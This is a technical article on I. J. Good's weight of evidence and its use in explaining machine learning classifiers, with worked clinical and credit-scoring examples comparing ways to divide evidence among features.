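# Weight of evidence as an explanation of machine learning predictions

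## Good's weight of evidence and the arithmetic of odds

The weight of evidence measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another. It is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the second is true. The statistician I. J. Good worked with the idea alongside Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre of the Second World War, and published on it from 1950 onwards. Since 2019, machine learning researchers have also used it to explain models' predictions to people.

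A classifier is a machine learning model that assigns an input to one of several classes, usually with a probability for each. The input might be a patient's record, and the classes "has the disease" and "does not have the disease". Each measured property of the input, such as the patient's temperature or the result of a scan, is a feature. When a classifier gives a patient an 18% probability of disease, a doctor may want to know which features raised that figure, which lowered it, and how much of it reflects how common the disease is. In *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations*, Alvarez-Melis, Vaughan and colleagues (2019) proposed answering these questions with a weight of evidence for each feature or group of features. They noted that the statistician David Spiegelhalter had recommended the measure for this purpose in a 2018 lecture, and they believed that nobody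 had yet tried it on complex models.

### One number, written two ways

Here h stands for a hypothesis, such as that a patient has a disease, and e for a piece of evidence, such as that she has a fever. P(h) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before taking the evidence into account. P(h | e), read "the probability of h given e", is the posterior, the probability afterwards. P(e | h) is the likelihood of h, which in this example is the probability that a patient with the disease has a fever. People often confuse P(e | h) with P(h | e), but the two can be very different. For example, nearly everyone with a rare infection may have a fever, even though very few people with a fever have that infection.

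The odds of a hypothesis with probability p are p/(1 − p), the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 1/2 corresponds to odds of 1, 2/3 to odds of 2, 9/10 to odds of 9, and 1/10 to odds of 1/9. The logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, is zero when the probability is 1/2, positive when it is higher and negative when it is lower. O(h) stands for the prior odds of hypothesis h, and O(h | e) for its posterior odds given evidence e.

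Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, a survey of 1985, defines the measure as the logarithm of the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds:

woe(h : e) = log ( O(h | e) / O(h) )

He reads the colon as "provided by", so this is the weight of evidence for h provided by e. The same number comes out of a comparison of how probable the evidence is under the hypothesis and under its negation:

woe(h : e) = log ( P(e | h) / P(e | not-h) )

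The fraction inside this logarithm is the likelihood ratio. To get from one definition to the other, start with Bayes' rule, which gives the posterior of h as P(h | e) = P(e | h) P(h) / P(e). For the negation it gives P(not-h | e) = P(e | not-h) P(not-h) / P(e). Divide the first equation by the second. P(e), the overall frequency of the evidence, cancels, and what remains is

O(h | e) = O(h) × P(e | h) / P(e | not-h)

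This is the odds form of Bayes' rule. Dividing both sides by O(h) and taking logarithms shows that the two definitions agree. Taking logarithms without dividing gives Good's verbal version, "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence = final log-odds".

Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues illustrate the equivalence with flu in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), which expands on the 2019 paper. If a fever roughly doubles the odds of flu, then a fever is about twice as likely in a patient with flu as in one without. A classifier outputs the posterior probability, so the total weight of an input is easy to compute as the log-odds of the output minus the log-odds of the class before the model has seen any features.

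### One patient

Suppose 10% of the patients who come to a clinic have the disease. One of them has a fever, which is four times as likely in people with the disease as in people without it, and a clear scan, which is half as likely. The prior odds are 0.10/0.90, or 1/9, and their natural logarithm (base e) is −2.197. The fever adds ln 4 = 1.386. The clear scan adds ln 0.5 = −0.693. So

−2.197 + 1.386 − 0.693 = −1.504

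Undoing the logarithm gives posterior odds of 0.222, or 2 to 9, and a posterior probability of 0.222/1.222, about 0.18. The sum assumes that fever and the scan result are unrelated both among people with the disease and among people without it.

Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such patients, 100 have the disease and 900 do not. If fever occurs in 80% of the ill and 20% of the others, and a clear scan in 40% of the ill and 80% of the others, then 100 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 32 ill patients and 900 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 144 patients without the disease have both a fever and a clear scan. Of those 176 people, 32 have the disease, which is 18%. Fever rates of 4% and 1% would have given the fever the same weight, because the weight depends only on the ratio of the two rates.

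Good and Turing mostly worked in decibans. A deciban is a unit of weight of evidence, ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The same patient in decibans is

−9.54 + 6.02 − 3.01 = −6.53

and ten to the power −0.653 is again 0.222. Nothing about the patient has changed, but the fever now has a weight of 6.02 where it had 1.386. A weight printed without the base of its logarithm is therefore close to meaningless, as the last column of this table shows.

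| Unit | Logarithm | Weight of the fever (ratio 4) | Likelihood ratio behind a weight of 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| natural ban | base e | 1.386 | 7.39 |
| bit | base 2 | 2 | 4 |
| ban | base 10 | 0.602 | 100 |
| deciban | ten times base 10 | 6.02 | 1.58 |

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggested in 2019 that an explanation might show only features whose weight of evidence is above 2 or below −2. They cited Good for this rule of thumb, but their formulas use "log" without specifying a base. With natural logarithms, the rule keeps only evidence at least seven times more likely under one hypothesis than under the other. In decibans, it would keep almost everything. Good thought one deciban, a ratio of about 5 to 4, was roughly the smallest difference in evidence that human judgment can detect, much as a decibel is about the smallest difference in loudness people can hear.

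### Peirce, Turing and Good

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described most of this in 1878. He defined the "chance" of an event as the ratio of favourable to unfavourable cases, which is the odds, and proposed its logarithm as a measure of belief. He chose the logarithm because independent arguments multiply chances, while the beliefs they produce ought to add. The degree of belief is then the sum of the arguments for, minus the sum of the arguments against. Peirce called this "balancing reasons" but distrusted it. Suppose one draws beans from a bag, returning each one, to guess the colour of a bean hidden under a thimble. One should be fairly sure that the hidden bean is black after drawing twenty black beans in a row, but should think the chance about even after drawing 1,010 black and 990 white. Balancing reasons would give the same degree of belief in both cases, because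 each has an excess of twenty black beans.

The difficulty is real, but it comes from treating every draw as a separate argument of fixed strength. The draws bear on the hidden bean's colour only through the unknown mixture in the bag, so they are not independent given that colour, and their weights do not simply add. Good (2003), in *The Accumulation of Imprecise Weights of Evidence*, thought Peirce had come "very close" to the best definition, almost in passing, although Peirce otherwise opposed this kind of probability.

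Turing reached the same idea independently. In *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, written during the war but posted in 2015, Turing (2015) considers whether a certain man died of heart failure. The man died in bed, his father died of heart failure, and his bedroom was on the ground floor. Two thirds of men who die of heart failure die in bed, compared with a quarter of other men, so dying in bed multiplies the odds of heart failure by 8/3, or 4.3 decibans. His father's death adds 3.8 decibans and the location of the bedroom adds 10. The total is 18.1 decibans, which multiplies the odds by 64.

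The word "ban" came from Banburismus, a procedure that used stationery printed in Banbury to break the German naval Enigma cipher. Good joined the work some weeks after it started and found his colleagues writing entries such as 3.6 decibans. He persuaded them to round to the nearest half-deciban, which saved much writing and eyestrain. When he remarked to Turing that the idea was essentially an application of Bayes' theorem, Turing answered, "I suppose so".

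Good (1950) first published the method in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*. In one example, a hat holds ten fair dice and one loaded die that comes up six a third of the time. Someone picks a die at random and throws eight sixes in nine throws. The prior odds that the die is loaded are 1 to 10, or −10 decibans. Each six adds about 3 decibans and the other throw subtracts about 1, so the evidence adds about 23. The posterior is therefore about 13 decibans, or odds of about 20 to 1 that the die is loaded. The sum is easy to do in one's head, which was much of the method's appeal. In the 1985 survey, Good argued that weight of evidence is almost as important a concept as probability itself, and that jurors, detectives and doctors would eventually express their judgments this way.

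### Why it has to be a logarithm

Good also argued that no other formula was suitable. His derivation in the 1985 survey starts from two requirements. First, the weight of e for h should depend only on P(e | h) and P(e | not-h), because it is hard to see what else could affect it. In a trial, these are the probabilities of the evidence given guilt and given innocence. Second, the posterior should depend only on the prior and the weight, so that the weight captures everything in the evidence that matters to the hypothesis.

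These two conditions tie the weight of evidence to the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, the posterior depends on the evidence only through the likelihood ratio, and for a given prior, different ratios give different posteriors. Two pieces of evidence with equal weight must therefore have equal likelihood ratios. Good concludes that the weight is an increasing function of the likelihood ratio, though strictly this step requires the measure to be reasonably smooth.

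His remaining requirement is that weights add, like weights in the pans of a scale. For two pieces of evidence,

woe(h : e1 and e2) = woe(h : e1) + woe(h : e2 | e1)

where the last term is the weight of e2 for someone who already knows e1. The likelihood ratio of the pair is the ratio for e1 multiplied by the ratio for e2 given e1. So the weight must be a function that turns products into sums, and among increasing functions only the logarithm does that, up to a constant multiplier. The multiplier is the choice of base.

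Good used the same requirements to criticize rival measures. The philosopher Paul Horwich had suggested measuring support by the difference P(h | e) − P(h). Good pointed out that, by this measure, a rise from 1/2 to 3/4 counts the same as a rise from 3/4 to certainty, and the same as an impossible rise from 0.9 to 1.15. Going from 1/2 to 3/4 multiplies the odds by 3, while going from 3/4 to certainty would take an infinite factor. Good's objection is also relevant to explanations of classifiers, which often report changes in probability.

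Alvarez-Melis and colleagues state the additivity requirement in 2019 as Good does, with woe(h : e2 | e1) as the second term. The list of Good's requirements in the appendix of the 2021 paper omits the conditioning, so the weight of e1 and e2 together equals the weight of e1 plus the weight of e2. This fails as a general rule. If e1 and e2 are the same fever, the fever's weight would have to equal twice itself, which is true only if the weight is zero. Under the conditional rule, the repeated fever adds zero weight because it is already known, as Good points out in 2003. The unconditional rule does hold when the pieces are independent given h and independent given not-h, which is how Good stated the theorem in 1950. The omission has little effect on the 2021 paper, whose main text conditions each piece of evidence on the ones before it, but a reader who takes the requirements from the appendix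 can get the arithmetic wrong.

### Neither a probability nor an amount of evidence

The probability of a hypothesis depends on its prior as well as on the weight of evidence. The patient's fever and scan together weigh +0.693 in favour of disease, but she still probably does not have it. The same evidence would give a posterior of 0.67 if the prior were one half, and about 0.02 if it were 1%. In Good's example, a crime is committed in London and the prior for any particular Londoner's guilt is roughly −70 decibans, so it takes 90 decibans of evidence to bring the odds of guilt to 100 to 1. Evidence worth 50 decibans, which is 100,000 times more likely if the suspect is guilty than if innocent, would leave the odds at 100 to 1 against guilt.

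The explanation researchers wanted the measure in large part because it excludes the prior. People tend to neglect priors when they judge posteriors. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues cite a study in which most doctors overestimated the probability of breast cancer by about a factor of ten. They propose showing the prior log-odds and the weights separately, so that a user can see how much of a prediction comes from the patient's data and how much from the frequency of the disease.

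In the discussion printed with Good's 1985 survey, the philosopher T. Seidenfeld gave an example in which weight and probability diverge. Two trials each yield 0 or 1 with equal probability, and both yield 1 with probability 0.05. Hypothesis A is that both yield 1, and hypothesis B is that the second yields 1. If the first trial yields 1, A and B become equivalent, and both have probability 0.1. A has risen from 0.05 and B has fallen from 0.5, so the evidence has positive weight for A and negative weight for B. Seidenfeld took this as a sign that the measure was incoherent as a guide to belief, and asked what he was supposed to do with it. Good replied that one adds it to the prior log-odds. That seems right and resolves the puzzle, because the weight measures a change in log-odds, and hypotheses with different priors can change by different amounts and end at the same probability.

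Seidenfeld also brought up the economist John Maynard Keynes, who in 1921 had used "weight" to mean the amount of evidence, which grows with every relevant fact, whichever side the fact favours. Good's weight is a balance and can shrink back to zero. A patient with one sign that multiplies the odds by four and another that divides them by four has a total weight of zero in Good's sense, and so does a patient whom nobody has examined. In Keynes's sense the first patient has more weight of evidence. Peirce had asked for much the same distinction when he wrote that a proper state of belief needs two numbers, one for the probability and one for the amount of knowledge behind it. Good called Keynes's notion "crummy" and compared it to weighing the paper on which the evidence is printed. As a substitute, he suggested adding up the sizes of the individual weights and ignoring their signs. For the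 patient with the fever and the clear scan, this gives 2.079, against a net weight of 0.693, and a display that shows only the net weight leaves out how much evidence there was.

### On average, evidence favours the truth

Suppose h is true, and an observation has several possible outcomes, the i-th with probability p_i if h is true and q_i if it is false. The average weight in favour of h is then the sum over outcomes of p_i ln(p_i/q_i), which is never negative. The average weight against h is the negative of this, the sum of p_i ln(q_i/p_i). Because ln x is at most x − 1 for every positive x, the average weight against h is at most the sum of p_i(q_i/p_i − 1), which is the sum of the q_i minus the sum of the p_i. Probabilities sum to 1, so this difference is at most zero, and the average weight in favour of h is therefore at least zero. It is zero only when every outcome is equally probable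 whether h is true or false, which means that the observation is irrelevant to h.

In the clinic, 80% of ill patients have a fever, which has weight +1.386, and 20% do not, which has weight ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.386. The average weight for an ill patient is +0.832. In *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*, Good credits the theorem to Turing and concludes that looking at new evidence is never wrong in expectation, if one ignores the cost of looking.

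The weight of evidence can easily favour the wrong hypothesis in a particular case. Four in ten of the ill patients have a clear scan, which counts as evidence that they are well. Turing also showed that when the weight follows a normal distribution, its variance in natural units is twice its average, which is a wide spread. In Good's example, the average weight in favour of the true hypothesis is 16 decibans, a factor of 40. But one time in six the evidence will come to less than 4 decibans, and about once in 740 it will favour the false hypothesis by a factor of more than 100. Good called this "perhaps the most terrifying theorem in mathematics".

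The theorem also assumes that the probabilities used to compute the weights are the true ones. A model that had swapped the two fever rates would give a fever the weight −1.386 and its absence +1.386, and for ill patients the average weight in favour of the truth would be −0.832.

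## Dividing the total weight among features

The total weight of an input is easy to compute, but when features depend on one another, there are several defensible ways to divide it among them.

Suppose a hospital database stores the result of one blood test in two columns. The test is positive in 80% of patients with the disease and 20% of those without it, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 4 and a weight of ln 4 = 1.386. The second column adds no information, so the two columns together also have a weight of 1.386. If 10% of patients have the disease, a positive result raises the log-odds from −2.197 to −0.811, which is a probability of 0.31.

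The simplest way to divide the total weight is the stand-alone rule, which weighs each column as if the other did not exist. It gives each column 1.386, but adding both weights to the prior log-odds produces log-odds of 0.575 and a probability of 0.64, more than twice the correct probability. The chain rule takes the columns in a fixed order and weighs each one given those before it, so the first column gets 1.386 and the second gets zero. The removal rule gives each column the amount by which the log-odds would fall if only that column were missing. Both columns get zero, because the other copy carries the same information. The averaging rule applies the chain rule in every possible order and averages the results, which gives each column 0.693.

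The opposite extreme from duplicates is a pair of features that are informative only together. Suppose that among ill patients, 40% have high levels of two hormones, 40% have low levels of both, and 10% have each of the two mixed patterns, with one hormone high and the other low. Among the other patients, 10% have both high, 10% have both low, and 40% have each mixed pattern. For a patient with two high levels, the likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.1 = 4, and the total weight is again 1.386. Neither level has any weight alone, because each hormone is high in half of the ill patients and half of the others.

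| Rule | Two copies of one test | Two hormones informative only together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stand-alone | 1.386 + 1.386 | 0 + 0 |
| Chain, in a fixed order | 1.386 + 0 | 0 + 1.386 |
| Removal | 0 + 0 | 1.386 + 1.386 |
| Averaging over orders | 0.693 + 0.693 | 0.693 + 0.693 |
| True total | 1.386 | 1.386 |

When features overlap, their stand-alone weights add up to more than the total weight, and their removal weights add up to less. When features are complementary, the stand-alone weights add up to less than the total and the removal weights to more. Chain and averaged weights always add up to the total.

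All four rules agree when the features are conditionally independent, both given the hypothesis and given its alternative. Knowing one feature then leaves the likelihood ratio of the others unchanged, so it makes no difference which features come first or which are missing. (If the alternative is a mixture of several classes, independence within each class is not enough.)

### The order of the features

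The chain rule is Good's addition formula, extended from two pieces of evidence to any number of features x1, x2, x3 and so on:

total weight = woe(h : x1) + woe(h : x2 | x1) + woe(h : x3 | x1, x2) + …

Each feature's term is the joint weight of that feature and all earlier ones, minus the joint weight of the earlier ones alone. When the terms are added, the intermediate joint weights cancel, so the sum always equals the total weight. Evidence that two features share is counted in the term of whichever comes first.

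Alvarez-Melis and colleagues build their explanations on this rule and warn that the order of the features may affect their weights. In 2021 they advised using known independencies among the features to choose an order, and otherwise ordering them at random or sorting them by weight. If the features are sorted, two patients with different symptoms can end up with different orders, and then the weight of a fever in one explanation is not comparable with its weight in the other.

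For black-box models, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggested in 2019 training the model that estimates the probabilities on random orders, to minimize the effect of ordering. In their experiment on handwritten digits, they shuffled the order of the 7 × 7 pixel blocks. This helps the estimator handle any order, but the weights still depend on which order is used. Even with perfectly known probabilities, the two database columns would get 1.386 and 0 in one order and 0 and 1.386 in the other. The 2019 paper is also inconsistent, because its formula conditions each group of features on the earlier ones, while its pseudocode, as printed, scores each group without conditioning. Taken literally, the pseudocode would count the blood test's 1.386 twice.

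Sometimes the features have a natural order. A nurse finds a fever before a doctor orders a scan, so the doctor wants the weight of the scan given the fever. Words in a sentence also have an order. A table of 59 measurements usually has no natural order, and even ten features can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways.

### Removing one feature at a time

The removal rule gives a feature the weight it would have at the very end of the chain, given all the others. Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko proposed this measure for explaining individual predictions in 2008. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, restate it under the name "weight of evidence" and apply it to image classifiers:

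WE_i(c | x) = log2 odds(c | x) − log2 odds(c | x without x_i)

Here c is the class and x_i is the feature. By Good's definition, the right-hand side is the weight of x_i for c given every other feature. The logarithm has base 2, so the weights are in bits.

Most classifiers cannot make a prediction with a feature missing. One remedy is to average the model's predictions over the values the feature might have had. The average should weight each prediction by the probability of that value given the other features, p(x_i | the rest), but this is hard to estimate, so Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko used the overall frequency of each value.

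The shortcut makes a large difference when features overlap. Suppose a classifier uses only the first of the two blood-test columns. Proper removal gives both columns a weight of zero, because the second column reveals the value of the first. The shortcut instead uses overall frequencies. The test is positive in 26% of patients, for whom the model predicts 0.308, and negative in 74%, for whom it predicts 0.027. The average is 0.10, the prior, so the first column gets a weight of ln 4 and the second gets zero. These weights correctly show which column the classifier uses, but they no longer measure what the column adds to the evidence in the rest of the record. If the classifier used both columns, the shortcut would also require predictions for patients with one positive and one negative copy, a combination absent from the training data.

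Zintgraf and colleagues replaced the overall frequencies with a distribution conditioned on the surrounding pixels. They point out that a pixel then gets a large weight only if it is relevant to the class and hard to predict from its neighbours. In their images, the weights became more concentrated around the object. They also removed whole patches at a time because they expected a network to be fairly robust to the loss of one pixel, though removing single pixels did have a measurable effect.

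They regard the lower weight on predictable pixels as an improvement, which it is for finding distinctive evidence. But the model can still depend on the information in a feature with a low removal weight. Each copy of the blood test has removal weight zero, yet deleting both lowers the probability from 0.31 back to 0.10.

### Averaging over every order

The averaging rule is an instance of the Shapley value, a formula from cooperative game theory for sharing a group's gains among its members. For a set S of features, let v(S) be their joint weight:

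v(S) = ln ( P(x_S | h) / P(x_S | not-h) )

where x_S is the values of the features in S. The empty set has v = 0, and the full set has the total weight. Consider an order of all d features in which exactly the members of S come before feature i. The chain rule gives feature i the weight v(S + i) − v(S). The |S| features before i can be arranged in |S|! ways and the d − 1 − |S| features after it in (d − 1 − |S|)! ways, out of d! orders altogether. The average over all orders is therefore

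φ_i = sum over S of [ |S|! (d − 1 − |S|)! / d! ] × [ v(S + i) − v(S) ]

with S running over every set of features that leaves out i. This is the Shapley value for v. With the two columns, S is either empty or contains the other copy, each with coefficient 1/2, and the result is (1.386 + 0)/2 = 0.693.

*An Efficient Shapley Value Computation for the Naive Bayes Classifier* (Lemaire, Clérot and Boullé, 2023) lists four properties, and by Shapley's theorem only this division has all four. The shares add up to v of the full set. Two features that add the same amount to every set get equal shares. A feature that never adds anything gets zero. If one v is the sum of two others, each feature's share under it is the sum of its shares under the other two. For weights of evidence, this means that a feature's share for flu against a cold, plus its share for a cold against bronchitis, equals its share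 for flu against bronchitis.

The derivation is short, but a published version for this v is hard to find. Lemaire and colleagues instead define v as the expected log-odds when some features are known and the others vary. For a naive Bayes classifier, which assumes conditionally independent features, they find that a feature's Shapley value is its weight of evidence minus its average weight over the population. In the earlier clinic example, a fever has weight 1.386 and the average over all patients, with and without fever, is −0.665, so the fever's Shapley value by their definition is 2.05. The averaging rule above gives 1.386. Scores from SHAP, a widely used tool that computes Shapley values, also depend on how the value of a set of features is defined.

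Lemaire and colleagues define the expected log-odds by averaging over the unknown features given the known ones, but their derivation uses the features' overall frequencies. These differ even in a naive Bayes model. For example, a fever makes the disease more likely, which raises the probability of an abnormal scan from 24% to 32%. Their formula is therefore exact for averages over the overall frequencies, but not for their stated definition. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (Lemaire and Clérot, 2026) states the reference distribution explicitly. It proves that with two classes, the weights of evidence and the Shapley values differ by a fixed constant per feature, so a comparison between two patients gives the same result with either.

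Averaging over orders treats copies fairly, but each copy's weight then depends on how many there are. A third copy of the blood test would cut the first column's share from 0.693 to 0.462, with no change in the patient, the test or the prediction. A test with a likelihood ratio of 10 has a weight of 2.30, which passes the ±2 threshold that Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggested for display. If it is stored in two columns, each gets a weight of 1.15 and neither is displayed. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) makes the general point that the modeller has to decide which features count as players and which are redundant, and that this choice can change the explanation.

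### Classifiers with exact formulas

For some classifiers the weights follow directly from the model. A naive Bayes classifier stores P(x_i | class) for each feature, so the weight of feature i for class 1 against class 0 is ln ( P(x_i | 1) / P(x_i | 0) ), and the total weight is the sum over the features. A naive Bayes classifier trained on the database with the duplicated column outputs 0.64, and weights of 1.386 and 1.386 explain that output correctly, even though the model itself is mistaken. The same two weights would be wrong for a classifier that had learned the overlap and output 0.31.

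Lemaire and colleagues study a version of naive Bayes that multiplies each feature's log-ratio by a coefficient between 0 and 1. Coefficients of one half on the two columns would restore the correct total, and each column would contribute 0.693.

Gaussian naive Bayes assumes that each feature follows a normal distribution within each class, with mean μ1 and standard deviation σ1 in class 1, and μ0 and σ0 in class 0. The weight of a value x is

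ln(σ0/σ1) + (x − μ0)²/(2σ0²) − (x − μ1)²/(2σ1²)

Suppose temperature averages 38.5 °C with a standard deviation of 1 among the ill, and 37 °C with a standard deviation of 0.5 among the others. A reading of 38 °C then has weight +1.18, while a reading of 34 °C has weight +7.18, which is overwhelming evidence of disease. This happens only because temperatures vary more in the ill group, so its bell curve is higher far from both means. A clinician might well object to this result, but the formula shows what causes it.

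Alvarez-Melis and colleagues gave an equivalent formula in 2021, but their printed condition for a positive weight has the wrong sign on the logarithm of the variance. They also interpret the condition to mean that the weight is positive when x is closer to the mean of class 1, with distance measured relative to the spread. A reading of 37.6 °C is 0.9 standard deviations from the mean of the ill and 1.2 from the mean of the others. Its weight is therefore positive under both the printed condition and the interpretation, but the formula gives −0.38. The condition and the interpretation are both correct when the variances are equal.

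Linear discriminant analysis drops the independence assumption. It treats the features jointly as normal, with different means in the two classes but one covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. With vectors of means μ1 and μ0 and midpoint m = (μ1 + μ0)/2,

total weight = (μ1 − μ0)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m)

The total is linear in x, but the features can be correlated, so there is again more than one way to divide it among them. Each rule still gives an exact answer. For the chain rule with two features, the second feature given the first is normal with mean μ_2 + ρ(σ_2/σ_1)(x_1 − μ_1) and variance σ_2²(1 − ρ²), where the subscripts now number the features and ρ is their correlation. The second feature's weight is the logarithm of the ratio of two such densities, one for each class.

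For example, suppose a skin thermometer's reading and the room temperature, each measured in its own standard deviations, have a correlation of 0.5 among both ill patients and other patients. Ill patients' skin readings average one unit higher than other patients', and the average room temperature is the same for both groups. One patient's skin reading is one unit above the midpoint between the two groups' averages, and the room is one unit warmer than average.

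| Rule | Skin reading | Room temperature | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stand-alone | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Chain, skin reading first | 1.000 | −0.333 | 0.667 |
| Chain, room first | 0.667 | 0 | 0.667 |
| Removal | 0.667 | −0.333 | 0.333 |
| Averaging over orders | 0.833 | −0.167 | 0.667 |
| Coefficient × distance from midpoint | 1.333 | −0.667 | 0.667 |

Room temperature alone is irrelevant to the disease. But once the skin reading is known, a hot room partly explains it, which counts against illness. The last row multiplies each coefficient of the linear formula by the feature's distance from its midpoint. Like the chain and averaged weights, these products add up to the total, but they match none of the four rules. They give the skin reading more weight than it has either alone or once the room temperature is known.

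### Logistic regression

Logistic regression assumes directly that the log-odds are linear, w·x + w0, where w holds one coefficient per feature and w0 is a constant. Subtracting the prior log-odds gives

total weight = w·x + w0 − ln(p1/p0)

where p1 and p0 are the frequencies of the two classes in the training data. If the analyst balanced the classes before training, the last term is zero. The formula involves no assumption about how the features depend on one another.

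Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2021) call w_i x_i the weight of feature i and describe this as the simplest coherent reading of the coefficients. They set w0 equal to the prior log-odds and w_i x_i + w0 equal to the log-odds given feature i alone. They say that this assumes the coefficients model no interactions between features, but it assumes more than that.

If the features are conditionally independent given the class, the total weight is the sum of their stand-alone weights. For that sum to match the linear formula at every input, the weight of each feature i must have the form w_i x_i + c_i, where the constants c_i add up to w0 − ln(p1/p0). So w_i x_i is the weight of feature i only if c_i is zero, which requires x_i = 0 to be equally probable in both classes. Setting w0 to the prior log-odds makes the constants sum to zero, but individual constants can still be nonzero.

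The clinic patient with a fever and a clear scan shows how far off this can be. Code fever as 1 and no fever as 0, and a clear scan as 1 and an abnormal one as 0. A fever has weight +1.386 and its absence −1.386, so the coefficient for fever is the difference, 2.773. A clear scan has weight −0.693 and an abnormal one ln(0.6/0.2) = +1.099, so its coefficient is −1.792. The constant w0 comes to −2.485, and

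−2.485 + 2.773 − 1.792 = −1.504

which is the right posterior. But w_i x_i gives the fever twice its weight and the scan more than two and a half times its weight. A yes/no feature coded 1 and 0 can never satisfy the condition unless it is useless, because if "no" is equally common in both classes, so is "yes".

The value of w_i x_i also depends on the units. If the log-odds rise by 2 for each degree Celsius, a temperature of 38 °C gives w_i x_i = 76. In Fahrenheit, the same patient gets 111.6, though the prediction is unchanged. Measuring each feature from its neutral value, the one equally probable in both classes, solves this. But a logistic regression does not contain that value, because it models the probability of the class given the features, and finding it requires data on how the features are distributed in each class. If the features are correlated within the classes, as the skin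 reading and the room temperature are, no choice of constants turns w_i x_i into a stand-alone weight.

### Bins and information value in credit scoring

Lenders who build scorecards routinely use the stand-alone weight, which they also call weight of evidence. They divide a variable into bins and compute, for each bin, the logarithm of the share of all good borrowers who fall in it divided by the share of all bad borrowers who do. (Some invert the ratio, which reverses the sign.) Suppose that 9,000 of 10,000 past borrowers repaid and 1,000 defaulted, and the variable is years at the current address.

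| Years at address | Repaid | Defaulted | Weight for repaying | Part of information value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 2 | 1,800 (20%) | 400 (40%) | −0.693 | 0.139 |
| 2 to 10 | 4,500 (50%) | 500 (50%) | 0 | 0 |
| Over 10 | 2,700 (30%) | 100 (10%) | +1.099 | 0.220 |

The prior log-odds of repaying are ln 9 = 2.197. For a borrower with less than two years at the address, they fall to ln(1,800/400) = 1.504.

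The last column leads to the information value, a summary of how well the variable as a whole separates the two groups. For each bin it multiplies the difference between the two shares by the weight, and it adds up the results:

information value = sum over bins of (share of good − share of bad) × weight

Here it is 0.358, the sum of the average weight for repaying among those who repaid (0.191) and the average weight for defaulting among those who defaulted (0.167). Neither average can be negative, by Turing's theorem that evidence on average favours the truth.

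The lender then replaces each raw value with the weight of its bin and fits a logistic regression to these weights. Zero now means neutral, which removes the problem with zero points, and a variable's effect no longer has to be linear in its raw value. If the variables were conditionally independent, every coefficient would be 1 and the constant would be the prior log-odds. When variables overlap, the coefficients adjust. Two copies of the address variable fit the data equally well with any pair of coefficients that add up to 1, so the regression gets their total weight right but doesn't determine how to divide it between them. Information value doesn't adjust for overlap, so each copy has the full 0.358.

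The bins are also a choice. If the lender merges the two lower bins, the merged bin contains 70% of the good borrowers and 90% of the bad ones. The weight of a year at the current address then shrinks from −0.693 to −0.251, and the information value drops to 0.270. Finer bins never lower the information value on the data that produced them, but they leave fewer borrowers in each bin, and a bin in which nobody happened to default has an infinite weight. The naive Bayes software that Lemaire and colleagues use cuts numeric variables into intervals by a criterion that, as Lemaire and Clérot describe it, trades accuracy against the complexity of the partition.

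## Estimating the weights for a black-box model

The exact formulas work because naive Bayes and related models contain, or imply, the probability of each feature value in each class. A neural network contains no such numbers. It turns a record into class probabilities, and a hospital that buys one may only be able to send it records and read the outputs. If the output includes a probability, the hospital can still calculate the total weight from it, but has to estimate how much of that total belongs to each feature.

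### Fitting likelihoods to the model's predictions

In 2021, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues proposed fitting a second model to estimate the missing likelihoods. The analyst collects a sample of inputs and labels each with the class the classifier predicts. The second model then learns how the features are distributed among inputs labelled "disease" and among inputs labelled "no disease". To explain the prediction for one patient, the analyst uses the second model to estimate the probability of her fever under each label, given the features that come earlier in the order, and takes the logarithm of the ratio.

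Fitting the second model is the demanding step, but the analyst does it only once. For a handful of features, the analyst can use a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump at every data point and adds the bumps up. For text or time series, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest networks that predict each item from the ones before it. For images, they suggest normalizing flows, which reshape a simple distribution into a complicated one. Where no such model is feasible, they use naive Bayes. They acknowledge that densities are hard to estimate for images, which limits the method.

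The labels come from the classifier's predictions because the weights are meant to explain the classifier. If it had learned that fever counts against the disease, labels from its predictions would give fever a negative weight, while the patients' true diagnoses would give it a positive one. The negative weight correctly explains the prediction, but it would mislead a doctor who took it for a medical fact.

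The weights need careful interpretation even as a description of the classifier, because they measure how strongly features are associated with its predictions in the sampled population. If the classifier uses only the first of the two identical blood-test columns, the unused column is just as strongly associated with the predictions, so it has the same stand-alone weight. In a chain, the unused column gets all of the pair's weight if it comes first.

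Using only the predicted class also causes a problem, because it discards the classifier's uncertainty. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues described the fitting data this way in 2019, as pairs of an input and a predicted class label. In the clinic example, a classifier with the correct probabilities gives patients with both a fever and an abnormal scan a 57% chance of disease, and everyone else less than 20%. If it reports only the more likely class, it labels 84 of 1,000 patients ill. All 84 have a fever, as do 176 of the other 916, so the weight of a fever comes out as ln(1/0.192) = 1.65, whereas the classifier's probabilities give 1.386. A clear scan gets a weight of minus infinity, because nobody labelled ill has one.

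More data will not help, because the label is a fixed function of the input. No complete record ever appears under both labels, so a perfect model of whole records would give every patient an infinite total weight. A smooth likelihood model gives finite weights, but they are still exaggerated. Suppose two equally common classes have normally distributed readings with means of −1 and +1 and a standard deviation of 1. A reading of 1 has weight 2. If each reading is instead labelled with its likelier class, normal distributions fitted to unlimited data give that reading a weight of 3.65. The exaggeration falls below 1% when the two means are six standard deviations apart, so it matters most for uncertain predictions, which are the ones people most want explained.

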